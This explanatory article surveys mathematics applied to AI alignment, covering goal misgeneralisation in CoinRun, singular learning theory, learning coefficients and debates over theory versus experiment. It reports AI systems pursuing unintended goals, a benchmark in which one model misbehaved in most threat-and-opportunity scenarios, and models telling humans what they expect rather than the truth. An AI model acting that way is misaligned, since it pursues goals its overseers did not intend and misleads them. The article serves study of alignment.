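# Mathematics in AI safety: the disciplines applied to alignment and what they have achieved

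## What alignment asks of mathematics

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its designers and users intend. Most alignment researchers work by experiment. They train a model, look for bad behaviour and adjust the training. A smaller number treat part of the problem as mathematics, using tools from fields such as algebraic geometry, statistics, physics, logic, probability and complexity theory. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey that invites mathematicians into the subject, groups its open problems by field. Most of these problems concern trained neural networks.

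### Networks, losses and language models

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. The largest networks have trillions of them. The function consists of simple layers, each feeding the next. A layer multiplies a list of numbers x by a matrix W, adds another list b, and applies a fixed nonlinear function σ to every entry, giving σ(Wx + b). A common σ replaces negative numbers with zero. The entries of W and b are the parameters, and nobody sets them by hand.

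Training sets them. Engineers choose a loss, a number L(w) that is small when the network with parameters w does well on the training examples. A computer then lowers the loss by gradient descent. At each step it works out how the loss slopes at the current parameters and moves them a little way downhill:

w ← w − η∇L(w)

Here ∇L is the list of slopes, one for each parameter, and η is a small step size. For example, with a single parameter and L(w) = (w − 3)², the slope at w = 0 is −6, so a step with η = 0.1 moves w to 0.6 and lowers the loss from 9 to 5.76. The next step moves w to 1.08 and lowers the loss to about 3.69. This loss has one lowest point, at w = 3, but a large network has an enormous number of parameter settings that fit the training examples about equally well, and much of the mathematics of alignment starts from this fact.

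A language model is a network that takes in text and predicts what comes next by giving a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The model's surprise at the actual next token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave that token. If the probability was one half, the surprise is 0.69; if it was one hundredth, the surprise is 4.61. The model's loss is its average surprise. Chat assistants begin as predictors of this kind. Developers then train them further to follow instructions, often by reinforcement learning, which scores a system's actions with a numerical reward and adjusts its parameters to increase that reward.

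Loss tracks ability well enough that OpenAI's chief scientist wants developers to compare their models by it (Pachocki 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham 2026) examines the figures that OpenAI published for 13 of its models, all measured on the same body of the company's own code. In these figures, loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. The figures measure how well a model predicts, but they don't show what it will do with that ability.

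### Bayes' rule and KL divergence

Bayes' rule says how to revise a probability when evidence arrives. Each hypothesis starts with a prior, its probability before the data. Multiply the prior by the probability that the hypothesis gave to the data, then rescale so that the results add up to one. The outcome is the posterior. Suppose one email in five is spam, and the word "prize" appears in half of all spam and in 5% of other mail. For an email with that word in it:

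- spam scores 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.10, and other mail scores 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.04;
- the posterior probability of spam is 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.04), or about 0.71.

The hypotheses can also be the parameter settings of a network. The posterior is then a distribution over all the settings, whereas gradient descent ends at one. Several theories that mathematicians bring to alignment are exact for the posterior but only suggestive for gradient descent.

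KL divergence measures how badly one probability distribution stands in for another. If the data come from r and an observer uses s, then KL(r‖s) is the observer's average extra surprise, the sum over all outcomes x of r(x) log(r(x)/s(x)). Suppose it rains on half of all days and a forecaster always gives rain a probability of 25%:

- KL(r‖s) = 0.5 log(0.5/0.25) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.75);
- this comes to 0.347 − 0.203, or about 0.144.

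The divergence is zero only when the two distributions match. Swapping r and s here changes it to 0.131, so it is not a distance. A language model's loss is the KL divergence from human writing to the model's predictions, plus a constant for how unpredictable human writing itself is. Training the model to lower its loss therefore means reducing this divergence.

### The coin at the end of the level

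Engineers test a trained system on examples that they kept out of training. A good score rules out mere memorisation, but it is weaker evidence about the system's goals. The test examples normally come from the same source as the training examples. Levine points out that two networks can fit that source through different internal mechanisms and behave differently only on inputs from elsewhere. Behaviour on such inputs is called out-of-distribution generalisation.

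The standard example comes from a video game. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, where a character starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. In all 100,000 computer-generated training levels, the coin sat at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The agent became good at the game. When the researchers then moved the coin to random reachable places, the agent still avoided the hazards but generally ignored the coin and went on to the end of the level.

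This is goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its skills on unfamiliar inputs but pursues a goal its designers did not intend. The reward was correct throughout. If the agent had died or got stuck, that would have been a capability failure instead. Langosco and colleagues consider capability failures less dangerous, because a capable agent with the wrong goal can use its skills to reach arbitrarily bad outcomes.

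A score alone can make the failure look like partial success. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the training, and their agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 altered levels. A program that chose at random among three rightward moves got the coin 55.50% of the time, because the coin often lay in its path. The researchers think the difference plausibly comes from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the trained agent was jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

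Bayes' rule explains why so much training did not help. The hypotheses "the reward is for reaching the right-hand end" and "the reward is for reaching the coin" assign the same probability to the data from every training level, so 100,000 levels leave the odds between them unchanged from the prior. The agent's bias towards the right-hand end therefore came from the learning method and the network, not from the data.

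Different training data would have separated the two possible goals, reaching the coin and moving right. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of training levels, the agent's goal generalised far better. Shah and colleagues reproduced the original failure in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of the level could handle coins placed anywhere. This fix is easy for someone who already knows which two goals to separate, but nobody has a list of such goals for a model trained on a large share of the world's text.

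Honesty may be the most troubling problem that alignment poses for mathematics. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) considers a model trained on answers that are always correct. The model may learn to give correct answers, or to give the answers a human engineer would give. Both policies are optimal in training, but they give different answers when the engineer would be wrong.

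Current language models also behave differently as conditions change. *AM-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for language-model agents, recorded almost no misbehaviour in scenarios with neither a threat nor an opportunity. With both present, Gemini 3 Flash misbehaved in 54.6% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in almost none. A tester who ran only the mild scenarios would have rated the two models about equally safe. This does not prove that Gemini learned a wrong goal in the way the coin agent did.

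### What mathematics would have to explain

The coin agent raises four questions, and researchers disagree about whether they call for deep theory or more experiments. One question is which solution training produces. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), starts from the fact that infinitely many functions can match the training data and diverge elsewhere. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, looked for patterns in which of these functions a network learns. They trained 108 agents to reach an object of a given colour and shape in a small maze, and retrained most of them on a second object. The agents then chose between pairs of objects they had never seen together. Their choices were consistent enough that a single score for each object predicted the more frequent choice in about 90%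 of held-out pairs. Shape tended to matter more than colour, and preferences from the first stage of training persisted through the second.

Brown and Young could predict much of this behaviour from the training history using a model with a few variables, but only in toy mazes. The theory is less advanced, and in September 2026 Levine listed a one-dimensional version of the coin game as an open problem. The problem is to find the probability that training a two-layer network of finite width produces "move right", and it was unsolved even for a width of two. One possible general answer is based on the learning coefficient, which measures how plentiful near-optimal parameters are around a solution.

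When tests cannot distinguish between two mechanisms, researchers can examine what the network represents internally. The coin agent had two parts, an actor that chose the moves and a critic that estimated the reward still to come. Langosco and colleagues found that the critic's estimates were much higher near the end of a level and that a visible coin had no discernible effect on them. They then built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. The critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, but the actor continued straight through all 114 times the agent reached it. Inferring the agent's goal from the critic would therefore have led to the wrong prediction of its behaviour. Interpretability, the attempt to work out from a network's internals how it computes its outputs, needs a theory of what counts as a concept inside a network and how to tell when the network uses it.

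Safety depends on both what an agent wants and what it believes. In Levine's example, a delivery drone with a harmless goal and a faulty map sets a pizza down in traffic. Behaviour alone does not reveal an agent's goal and beliefs separately, because the same actions fit many pairings of the two. Having a goal also needs a definition. Langosco and colleagues proposed one that uses Bayes' rule to compare two explanations of an agent's path, that it pursues some reward or that it follows a fixed rule from observation to action. In a small grid world, the posterior probability of goal pursuit was 0.9999 for an agent heading to the wrong place and 0.07 for one that had lost its way. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger worlds. The definition also requires the agent to earn "low" reward, but *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that "low" is never formally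 defined.

Finally, alignment needs guarantees about how a system will behave. A system that fails 0.3% of the time still has about a one in twenty chance of passing 1,000 independent tests without a failure, and at a million uses a day it would fail 3,000 times daily. Stronger assurance requires either a proof that covers every input or a sound way to estimate the chance of events too rare to observe. A proof requires a formal specification, which is a precise mathematical statement of what the system must do.

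### Four levels of result

Work on these questions ranges from pure theorems to tools in daily use, and a single scale helps to compare it:

1. a theorem about an idealised learner or agent;
2. confirmation on small trained networks;
3. confirmation on large language models;
4. a change in how developers train, test or monitor the models they deploy.

A theorem at level 1 may never reach level 4, because its proof can depend on conditions that no real system meets, such as unlimited computing power or exact use of Bayes' rule. For this reason, AISI asks for guarantees about agents that can run on the hardware used for today's largest models.

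A guarantee of near-optimal average reward in training does not guarantee that a system has learned the intended goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem, called goal misgeneralisation, using a mouse that searches mazes for cheese, which is usually in the top-left corner. Ordinary training maximises the average reward over a fixed mix of mazes and stops within some small margin ε of the best possible average. Suppose total reward in a maze lies between 0 and 1, and going to the corner reduces the mouse's reward in only a fraction α of the training mazes. A mouse that always heads for the corner then falls at most α short of the best possible average. If α is no larger than ε, training can stop with a mouse that has learned to seek the corner instead of the cheese.

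Their alternative uses regret, the shortfall from the best reward possible in a given maze. An adversary keeps choosing the mazes where the current policy has the most regret, and training aims to reduce that worst-case regret. A mouse that ignores the cheese therefore soon meets mazes with the cheese somewhere else. In a strong level 1 result, Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that any policy within ε of the best on this objective comes within ε of the best reward on every mix of the mazes, including mixes it never saw in training.

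At level 2, the result held in part. In grid-world experiments, existing regret-based methods resisted goal misgeneralisation better than ordinary training, but they did not always find the policy the theorem describes, and some agents still pursued the wrong goal. The theorem also assumes that the trainer can generate situations that distinguish the two goals and can score behaviour in them correctly. A maze simulator allows both, but a developer who wants to know whether a language model gives true answers, or only answers people would accept, has no such simulator, and people misjudge the cases that would distinguish the two.

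## The case for deep mathematics and the objections to it

Developers have no simulator that would expose a language model's wrong goals, so some mathematicians conclude that alignment needs a theory of what training produces inside a network, and that this theory will have to use advanced mathematics. Timaeus, a research organisation whose founders began planning it in June 2023, set out to make breakthroughs in alignment "using deep ideas from mathematics and the sciences".

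The argument has three premises:

- people cannot reliably align a system that they do not understand;
- safety has to work the first time, while developers can improve a system's abilities by trial and error;
- mathematicians already have theories that describe systems like neural networks.

Someone who accepts the need for understanding may still doubt that algebraic geometry will supply it.

### Understanding before alignment

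Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) make the fullest case for understanding in *You Are What You Eat*. They start from current practice, in which developers align models mostly by choosing training data. Hoogland (2025) writes in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* that alignment techniques are ordinary training techniques with different data. For example, reinforcement learning improves a network's reasoning when the reward comes from an automatic checker of mathematical answers, and makes it more polite when the reward comes from human preferences.

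On this view, the data shape a network's internal structure, and that structure determines how the network behaves in new situations. Developers choose the data and see some of the behaviour, but they know little about the structure. Networks with the same loss and the same results on familiar inputs may differ internally, so these measures can't establish what a network has learned. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues want researchers to learn to "read" networks, by giving interpretability a basis in statistics, and to "write" them, by working out what effect each pattern in the data will have. They cite research in which people easily undid safety fine-tuning, the extra training meant to stop harmful answers. This suggests that the fine-tuning had changed little of the networks' internal structure.

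The coin agent shows that the premise is too strong. Moving the coin in a few training levels greatly improved the agent's goal without anyone needing to understand the network. Developers need to understand the network when they cannot list the wrong goals in advance, as is usually the case with a large language model.

Other researchers think such understanding is out of reach and would put the effort into guardrails and policy. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues reply that sparse autoencoders, a simple tool for picking out concepts in a network's internal activity, have already found a good deal of readable structure in large language models. They also quote the astronomer Arthur Eddington, who wrote in 1926 that the inside of a star seemed less accessible than anywhere else in the universe. They concede that the degree of understanding safety requires may well be unattainable.

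### Safety on the first attempt

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on a mathematical theory of agents, argues in Petillo's *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy* that developers who rely on trial and error may build very capable systems long before they know how to align them. A crude search that keeps whatever succeeds will eventually produce capable agents, as evolution produced the human brain. But nothing similar leads the search to human values, which Kosoy regards as a tiny part of the space of possible values, fixed by accidents of evolution.

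Trial and error also gives poor warning of abrupt changes in behaviour. Researchers can measure a trend in today's models and extrapolate it, but the trend may not hold beyond the last measurement. Without an explanation of the trend, they cannot predict when it will break. Kosoy thinks that correcting the extrapolation after each surprise may be too slow.

Hoogland supports this argument with the history of the steam engine. Engineers had improved it mostly by tinkering, and higher pressures and temperatures got more work from the same fuel. In 1817 the boiler of a steam packet exploded at Norwich, killing ten people. Parliament set up a select committee, which recommended wrought iron in place of cast iron, safety valves, and pressure tests before use. It also asked for longer-term research into how engines behaved at higher pressures. Thermodynamics and the kinetic theory of gases brought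 a deeper understanding two to five decades later. Hoogland compares safety valves with today's guardrails and pressure tests with today's tests for dangerous capabilities. AI has no counterpart to thermodynamics yet. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues extend the comparison to nuclear power plants, which they think could not run safely without nuclear physics.

This history only partly supports the premise. The committee's practical remedies needed no thermodynamics, and its members worked them out by studying an accident after it happened. If AI failures stay on that scale, engineers can learn from them in the same way. The case for theory is stronger when a failure is too large to recover from, or when there is no distinct accident to investigate. Levine describes a danger of the second kind, gradual disempowerment, in which competition pushes people to hand decisions to AI systems they do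 not understand. Companies, governments and armies have stayed roughly in line with human interests because humans staff them, and they may drift away once AI agents do most of the work.

A proven guarantee can also fail on the first attempt if one of its assumptions is false. Suppose a designer proves that a bridge will stand as long as the load stays below some limit, but then a modest wind pushes the bridge in time with its own swing and it falls. The reasoning was valid, but the model of the bridge left out motion. Sceptics expect the same of safety proofs for AI, because an AI system's surroundings are so complicated that any assumption simple enough to write down will probably be false somewhere. Defenders answer that such resonance follows from the ordinary equations of a swinging body, so an engineer who used them would find the danger without having thought of it beforehand. Engineers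 can't yet do the same for neural networks, because nobody knows which equations apply to them.

Sceptics also doubt that a perfect method is worth waiting for, and a puzzle about coins illustrates why. Someone will flip a fair coin 21 times, and a player must say whether heads or tails came up more often. One machine is easy to build but has a 1% chance of misreading each flip. Another never makes a mistake but has only a 50% chance of being ready in time. The rough machine gives the right answer about 97% of the time, because it seldom misreads a flip and a misreading can change the answer only when the count is close. A player who bets on the perfect machine is right 75% of the time, because half the time it is not ready and the player has to guess. The rough machine's high accuracy also depends on each misreading being independent of the others. The mistakes of an AI system with the wrong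 goal would share a cause, so many could happen at once.

The theory may take longer to develop than the time available. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which worked on such theory before the rise of deep learning, turned to outreach and policy because its leaders thought too little time remained. Kosoy told Petillo that AI capable of threatening human survival was probably still decades away. That is harder to believe now, because Levine reports that AI systems' time horizon rose from seconds in 2019 to about sixteen hours by May 2026. The time horizon is how long a skilled human would need for the software tasks that the systems complete about half the time. Kosoy's other reason for continuing, which does not depend on a forecast, is that researchers will still need something useful to do with the time if governments manage to delay dangerous AI.

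### How well the mathematics fits

Hoogland's optimism rests on an analogy with the physics of heat. Classical mechanics describes how a pendulum swings, but a real pendulum also slows down because friction transfers its energy to the motion of countless particles. Physicists accounted for this with free energy, which combines the energy they can measure with a term for what is hidden in the particles. Statistical physics later explained that term through the behavior of the particles.

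Singular learning theory makes a similar change to the study of learning. Sumio Watanabe has developed it over more than two decades for models in which many parameter settings give the same function. It replaces the loss with a quantity that also reflects how common near-optimal settings are. Calculating this quantity requires algebraic geometry, which studies the shapes formed by solutions of polynomial equations.

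Most of the theory's results concern Bayesian learning rather than gradient descent, a gap Hoogland acknowledges. The plan is to treat training as if it were Bayesian, derive predictions, and test them on real networks.

Speakers at the Sydney Mathematical Research Institute's *Focus Period, ‘Mathematical Science of AI Safety’*, described more gaps. Experiments suggest that certain sampling methods can measure the geometry of the loss in very large networks, but Ronan Hitchcock said their success is poorly understood in theory and surprising in several respects. Simon Pepin Lehalleur noted that singular learning theory does not by itself explain how structure in the source of the data appears in the geometry. This limitation is serious because *You Are What You Eat* is about how structure in the data becomes structure in the model.

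Timaeus's programme assumes that training organises a network through sudden changes called phase transitions. Timaeus said the strongest criticism it knew of was that nobody had shown how common these changes are, or whether they make a good target for alignment.

Kosoy thinks deep learning still lacks a good theory. On arbitrary data, training can fail even when the network could represent the right answer exactly, because finding that answer would take too much computation. Real data must have some property that makes learning feasible, but nobody has described that property mathematically. Kosoy therefore studies agents in general and hopes the results will be useful in practice indirectly. A later theory of deep learning might connect with them, or engineers might build new kinds of AI from algorithms they understand. If neither happens, engineers could design systems by analogy with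 simpler ones whose properties have been proved.

The premise is therefore too strong. Mature mathematics exists for learners that resemble neural networks in some respects, but experiments must determine how much of it applies to neural networks.

### Theory's record in deep learning

Engineers built deep learning with little help from theory. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues grant that today's abilities required essentially no theoretical understanding of how a network's structure affects its generalisation. Kosoy's example is the nonlinear function inside each layer, where engineers found by trial and error that replacing negative numbers with zero worked better than the smooth curve they had used before. There are exceptions, such as muP, a scaling theory that developers use.

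Practice has often come before theory elsewhere too. People gambled for thousands of years before anyone worked out the laws of probability, and central banks are much older than macroeconomics. But in computing, logicians worked out what a general-purpose computer could do before engineers built one.

The usual reply is that a developer who tries a hundred designs needs only one to work, while a safety method has to work every time. This relies on the earlier premise about first attempts, so it will not persuade anyone who rejected that premise. It also leaves the problem that if theorists take ten years to explain a kind of network, engineers may have stopped using it by then. Kosoy's defence is to aim for results that hold for any learning system, whatever algorithm it uses. Algorithms are mathematical objects, so theorists can study one that nobody has run, whereas physicists can do little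 without data.

Kosoy wants theory alongside experiment. In a healthy field, Kosoy argues, experiments would give theorists something to explain, and theorists would suggest which experiments to run. When Petillo asked whether this was happening, Kosoy named singular learning theory as an area with closer links to experiment and admitted that Kosoy's own work had far fewer.

### Stating the problem

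Some sceptics within the field say they know of almost no well-defined mathematical problem whose solution would help much with alignment. Economics and physics also have few problems of this kind, because stating a difficult question precisely is often most of the work of answering it.

Levine's survey tries to supply some. It asks for "civic" mathematics, in which mathematicians choose problems for their benefit to humanity as well as their beauty, and it sets three targets for AI systems:

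- *legible*, meaning that researchers can understand how a system represents concepts;
- *steerable*, meaning that simple interventions change its behaviour in predictable ways;
- *cooperative*, meaning that its dealings with people and other AI systems turn out well for humanity.

Each field comes with at least one open problem, and a public repository holds many more. Candidate problems are easy to produce, and in July 2026 an AI model drafted about 200 pages of them for Levine in one night, but problems that matter are harder to find. Levine offers the published ones as ways into the subject, and many concern the simplest interesting case, such as the coin game with a two-layer network of width two. Solving that case would be a level 1 result.

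Kosoy hopes that a mathematical theory of agents will yield a rigorous definition of an aligned agent. Researchers could then try to prove that a particular algorithm is safe. If they couldn't prove it fully, they could base the claim on a few explicit conjectures supported by strong evidence, as cryptographers do. Arguments about whether a design is safe would then depend less on intuition.

Critics reply that the real difficulty is settling what "aligned" means, which has to happen before the mathematics can begin. Levine's own examples show how that step can go wrong. A tool that proves inequalities for mathematicians can return a correct, computer-checked proof of a weaker statement than the one its user had in mind. In another example, a company wants to recommend articles that benefit its readers. If it leaves "benefit" undefined and measures time spent on the site, articles that make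 people angry or anxious can score well, and a theorem about time on the site would not fix that.

Kosoy largely agrees with the critics that the field lacks the concepts it needs. The summary of Kosoy's closing lecture in Sydney calls for conceptual breakthroughs that meet "strict standards of mathematical and philosophical rigour". They disagree about whether mathematics helps people find these concepts or only helps refine them afterwards.

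AIXI, Marcus Hutter's definition of an ideal agent, is evidence that deep mathematics can help with AI safety. The agent treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis about the world, gives simpler programs a higher prior probability, and acts to maximize expected reward. Once Hutter had written this down, researchers could see exactly what was wrong with it. No computer can run it, even in principle, and it assumes the outside world is simpler than the agent. Kosoy's research programme grew out of repairing such faults. But Kosoy also considers AIXI very unsafe, because its definition doesn't specify what the agent should want. So far, the mathematics has done more to clarify what an agent is than what would make one safe.

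### The risk of speeding up AI

A theory of how data shape a network would also help people who only want a more capable network. Timaeus acknowledged this risk when it started, both for its research and for its efforts to bring more scientists into the subject. It promised measures to manage the risk, and argued that scientists would turn to AI anyway, so the important questions were when they would start contributing to alignment and what they would work on. Kosoy is also cautious, and declined in the interview to speculate about what would make AI more powerful.

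The worry that this research could also advance capabilities is stronger if alignment techniques are, as Hoogland describes them, ordinary training techniques with different data. In that case, someone who knows how to choose data that make a model honest probably also knows how to choose data that make it better at programming. Hoogland hopes for precise control over both capabilities and values. A full theory might also lead to faster training methods.

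Defenders reply that foundational mathematics is among the safety work least useful for building stronger systems, and that safety has more to gain from it because developers have built their systems without it. Both replies are most convincing while the theory is weak, because a theory that reached level 4 and changed how companies train their models would be hard to reserve for safety.

Critics who argue that theory never helps anyone build better networks cannot easily also argue that it will dangerously speed up AI development. Both can be true only if future theory turns out much more useful than past theory, which is what its supporters predict.

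Levine suggests that the safest course may be not to build superhuman systems until there is a sound science of AI.

### Institutions and people

Organised support for mathematical work on alignment has grown since 2023. Mathematicians and alignment researchers held a summit on singular learning theory from 19 June to 1 July that year, with a week of tutorials and a week of research talks. Lin (2023) wrote in the announcement, *Singular Learning Theory and Alignment Summit 2023*, that understanding what an AI system knows, and how it came to know it, "will not solve AI alignment on its own". Timaeus started soon after the summit with a grant of $142,000.

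ILIAD, a conference in Berkeley for more than 100 people, followed in the summer of 2024. Its topics included singular learning theory, causality, the theory of agents, and computational mechanics, which studies how a system must represent a process to predict it. The organisers scheduled a second conference for August 2025 and a third for August 2026. Iliad now also runs intensive courses, including a month-long one for mathematicians, physicists and theoretical computer scientists.

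The Sydney programme ran from 3 November to 12 December 2025. Daniel Murfet, Susan Wei and Geordie Williamson organised it because many mathematicians wanted to contribute but had no clear way to start. The speakers included Hutter, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, the learning theorist Peter Bartlett, and Chris Olah, who leads interpretability research at Anthropic.

These events draw partly on the same small group. Murfet and Wei helped write *You Are What You Eat*, and Murfet, Hoogland and Kosoy were all announced as speakers at the first ILIAD. The number of events is therefore weak evidence that mathematicians in general accept the argument.

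Governments have also provided funding. UK AISI's *Research Areas in Learning Theory* describes the Alignment Project, an international fund of over £15 million backed by governments, companies and philanthropists. The fund covers alignment and control research broadly, so mathematics is only part of its scope. AISI includes learning theory because it hopes to use the factors that shape learning as means of control.

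The best-known recruit is Jacob Tsimerman, who won the Fields Medal in July 2026 for helping to prove the André–Oort conjecture, a problem linking geometry and number theory. After the award, he announced that he would leave the University of Toronto to work on AI safety at OpenAI (Rieger, 2026, *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math’s highest prize*). He had co-written a paper the year before on ways that AI could kill most or all of humanity. He considers AI safety the most important question of our time and thinks the best place to work on it is inside an AI laboratory. These reasons leave open whether the solution will come from deep mathematics.

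## Algebraic geometry and statistics: which solution learning prefers

The agent that ran past the coin had learned one of many parameter settings that fit its training levels. Singular learning theory uses the shape of the set of best-fitting settings to predict which of them a learner that follows Bayes' rule will favour.

### Where classical statistics breaks down

Classical statisticians judge a model largely by its number of parameters. More parameters give a model more freedom to fit noise, so it needs more data before anyone can trust its predictions. Levine cites a proof that a two-layer neural network with 2n + d parameters can fit any labels on n points in d dimensions, and experiments in which large networks reached zero training error on labels that were pure noise. Such networks usually predict new examples well when trained on real data, although the classical count implies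 that they should memorise that data and fail on new examples.

The calculation behind the count assumes that different parameter settings always give different predictions, so there is a single best setting. It also assumes that the loss curves upward from this setting in every direction, like the inside of a bowl. Statisticians call a model regular if both assumptions hold.

Both fail in a neural network. If all the weights leading out of a neuron (one entry in a layer's output) are zero, the weights leading into it can have any values without affecting the result. In a layer that replaces negative numbers with zero, doubling a neuron's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones also leaves the function unchanged. The best settings therefore form a curve or surface of constant loss. Where branches of this set cross or meet in a sharp point, the set has a singularity, meaning it does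 not look smooth there at any magnification.

The smallest example is a network with one neuron and no nonlinear function. It multiplies its input x by a and then by b, giving abx. If the correct output is always zero, the average squared error is proportional to a²b². The error is zero on the lines a = 0 and b = 0, which cross at the origin.

### The learning coefficient

Watanabe's theory measures the volume of settings around the best ones. If a and b each range from −1 to 1, the possible settings form a square of area 4. The area where the error is at most ε is πε for the bowl a² + b² and 4√ε(1 + log(1/√ε)) for a²b², which is zero on the crossed lines. Here and below, log is the natural logarithm.

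| Allowed error ε | Area for a² + b² | Area for a²b² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.03 | 1.32 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0003 | 0.22 |
| 0.000001 | 0.000003 | 0.03 |

Reducing the allowed error a hundredfold also shrinks the area of near-optimal settings a hundredfold in the bowl, but only six- or sevenfold around the crossed lines. At an allowed error of 0.0001, the area around the crossed lines is about 700 times as large as the bowl's.

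For a very broad class of losses, the volume of settings with error at most ε behaves, as ε goes to zero, like

c ε^λ (log(1/ε))^(m−1)

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, the whole number m is its multiplicity, and c is a constant. The prior weights each part of the parameter space in the volume. The bowl has λ = 1 and m = 1, while a²b² has λ = 1/2 and m = 2. A regular model with d parameters has λ = d/2, so 2λ acts as an effective number of parameters. In a singular model, λ is often well below d/2.

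### Resolution of singularities

Reading off λ is easy when the error is a product of powers, such as a²b². For other functions, finding λ requires a theorem that Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964. The theorem implies that new coordinates y₁, y₂, … can turn the error near any of its zeros into a product of even powers, y₁^(2k₁) y₂^(2k₂) …, times a factor that never vanishes. The change of coordinates also stretches or squeezes volume, by a second product of powers with exponents h₁, h₂ and so on. Each coordinate that appears in the error gives a ratio (hᵢ + 1)/(2kᵢ). The smallest ratio is λ, and m is the number of coordinates with that ratio.

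For the bowl, substituting a = u and b = uv turns the error into u²(1 + v²), and a small patch of area du dv corresponds to an area |u| du dv in the old coordinates. So k = 1 and h = 1 for u, and the ratio is 2/2 = 1. The factor 1 + v² is never zero, so v contributes nothing. The error a²b² needs no change of coordinates, and a and b each give a ratio of 1/2, so m is 2.

Geometrically, the change of coordinates pulls apart branches that meet at a singular point until they cross cleanly. Nobody can do this by hand for a large network, so researchers estimate λ by sampling.

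### Watanabe's two laws

Watanabe's main theorem concerns the free energy of a model, written Fₙ. To find it, take the probability that each parameter setting gives to all n samples together, average this over the prior, and take minus the logarithm. A low free energy means that the model, prior included, predicted the data well. For large n,

Fₙ = nSₙ + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a remainder that stays bounded.

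Here nSₙ is the total surprise of an observer who already knew the true distribution. No model can do better than this on average. The term λ log n is the added surprise from having to find good parameters. After n samples, the data have ruled out settings with an error much larger than 1/n but cannot separate those with a smaller one. The remaining settings occupy a volume of about (1/n)^λ, and the negative logarithm of that volume is λ log n. The log log term slightly reduces the total in cases such as the crossed lines, where near-optimal settings are slightly more plentiful than λ alone implies. In a regular model, the added surprise is (d/2) log n, which is the penalty in the Bayesian information criterion, a standard formula for comparing statistical models.

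A second law gives the expected error on new data when predictions are averaged over all parameter settings, weighted by posterior probability. After n samples, the expected KL divergence from the truth to this average prediction is close to λ/n. A regular model with a million parameters has λ = 500,000, so its expected error after ten million samples is 0.05. A singular model of the same size with λ = 10,000 has an expected error of 0.001, so parameter count alone doesn't determine how well a model can generalise.

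Among parameter settings that fit the truth exactly, those with the smallest λ around them take a growing share of the posterior, even without an added complexity penalty. The proofs assume independent samples, a real-analytic loss (one that equals a power series near every point), and a mild bound on the loss's variance. They also assume that the problem is realisable, meaning some parameter setting gives the true distribution exactly. These are level 1 results because no language model exactly reproduces the source of human text.

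### When a simpler solution beats a better one

The free energy of a single region of parameter space is roughly nL + λ log n, where L is the loss of the best setting in the region and λ is its coefficient. The posterior favours the region with the lower free energy. Suppose one solution has a loss of 0.010 and a coefficient of 50, and a simpler one has a loss of 0.012 and a coefficient of 10.

- At 100,000 samples the accurate solution scores 1,000 + 576 = 1,576 and the simple one 1,200 + 115 = 1,315, so the simple one wins.
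- At a million samples the scores are 10,691 and 12,138, and the accurate one wins.

The two are equal when n/log n = 40/0.002 = 20,000, or at about 248,000 samples. If the smaller terms cancel, the odds in favor of the simple solution fall from 100:1 to 1:100 over a range of about 5,000 samples around that point, which is the Bayesian form of a phase transition.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues warn that this trade-off could undermine alignment. Even if developers specify what they want so well that the intended behaviour has the lowest possible loss, with finite data the posterior can favour a shortcut that complies in most cases. The shortcut may need far fewer effective parameters than a system of values full of exceptions and fine distinctions. They add that compressing a finished model to run on a phone or robot also trades accuracy for simplicity, which could make the problem worse.

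More data of the same kind fixes this only if the intended solution has the lower loss. In the coin game the two goals did equally well in training, so nL cancels and only the coefficients matter. According to *Patterning*, a 2026 paper on choosing data to shape a network's structure, the coefficient determines which algorithm the posterior favours among alternatives of equal loss. If the coefficients differ by 2, 100,000 samples multiply the odds in favour of the simpler goal by about ten billion. The odds change here, unlike in the earlier comparison of two exact hypotheses, because a region of parameters also contains near misses, and more data eliminate them faster around the more complex solution.

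The theory does not guarantee that the favoured solution is the intended one. It might be "go to the coin" or "move right", depending on which the network can represent with more freedom to vary its weights. A small coefficient also does not guarantee a mechanism that people can read. Levine lists the connection between the two as an open problem for a small network that does clock arithmetic. Researchers have found a readable algorithm in trained networks of this kind, but nobody has proved that the fits with the smallest coefficient must use it. The first interesting case has nine hidden neurons.

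### The same coefficient as a length in bits

The learning coefficient also measures how briefly what a model has learned can be described. Under the minimum description length principle, the best explanation of some data is the one that gives the shortest complete message. This message first describes a probability distribution, then gives the data in a code based on that distribution. Describing the distribution more precisely makes the first part longer and the second part shorter.

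Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, extended this principle to singular models. They proved that some code of this kind exceeds the ideal length, which a sender who knew the true distribution could reach, by only

λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a bounded term.

The proof begins with a finite grid of distributions, fine enough that every distribution in the model lies within a small KL divergence ε of a grid point. The more parameter settings that give nearly the same distribution as a grid point, the shorter that point's code. The best ε is proportional to 1/n, because n samples are too few to justify a finer grid. The volume law then gives a code length of about λ log n for the grid point. With a million samples, the code is about 1,000 bits long if λ is 50 and 200 bits if λ is 10. The theorem again assumes a realisable problem and independent samples.

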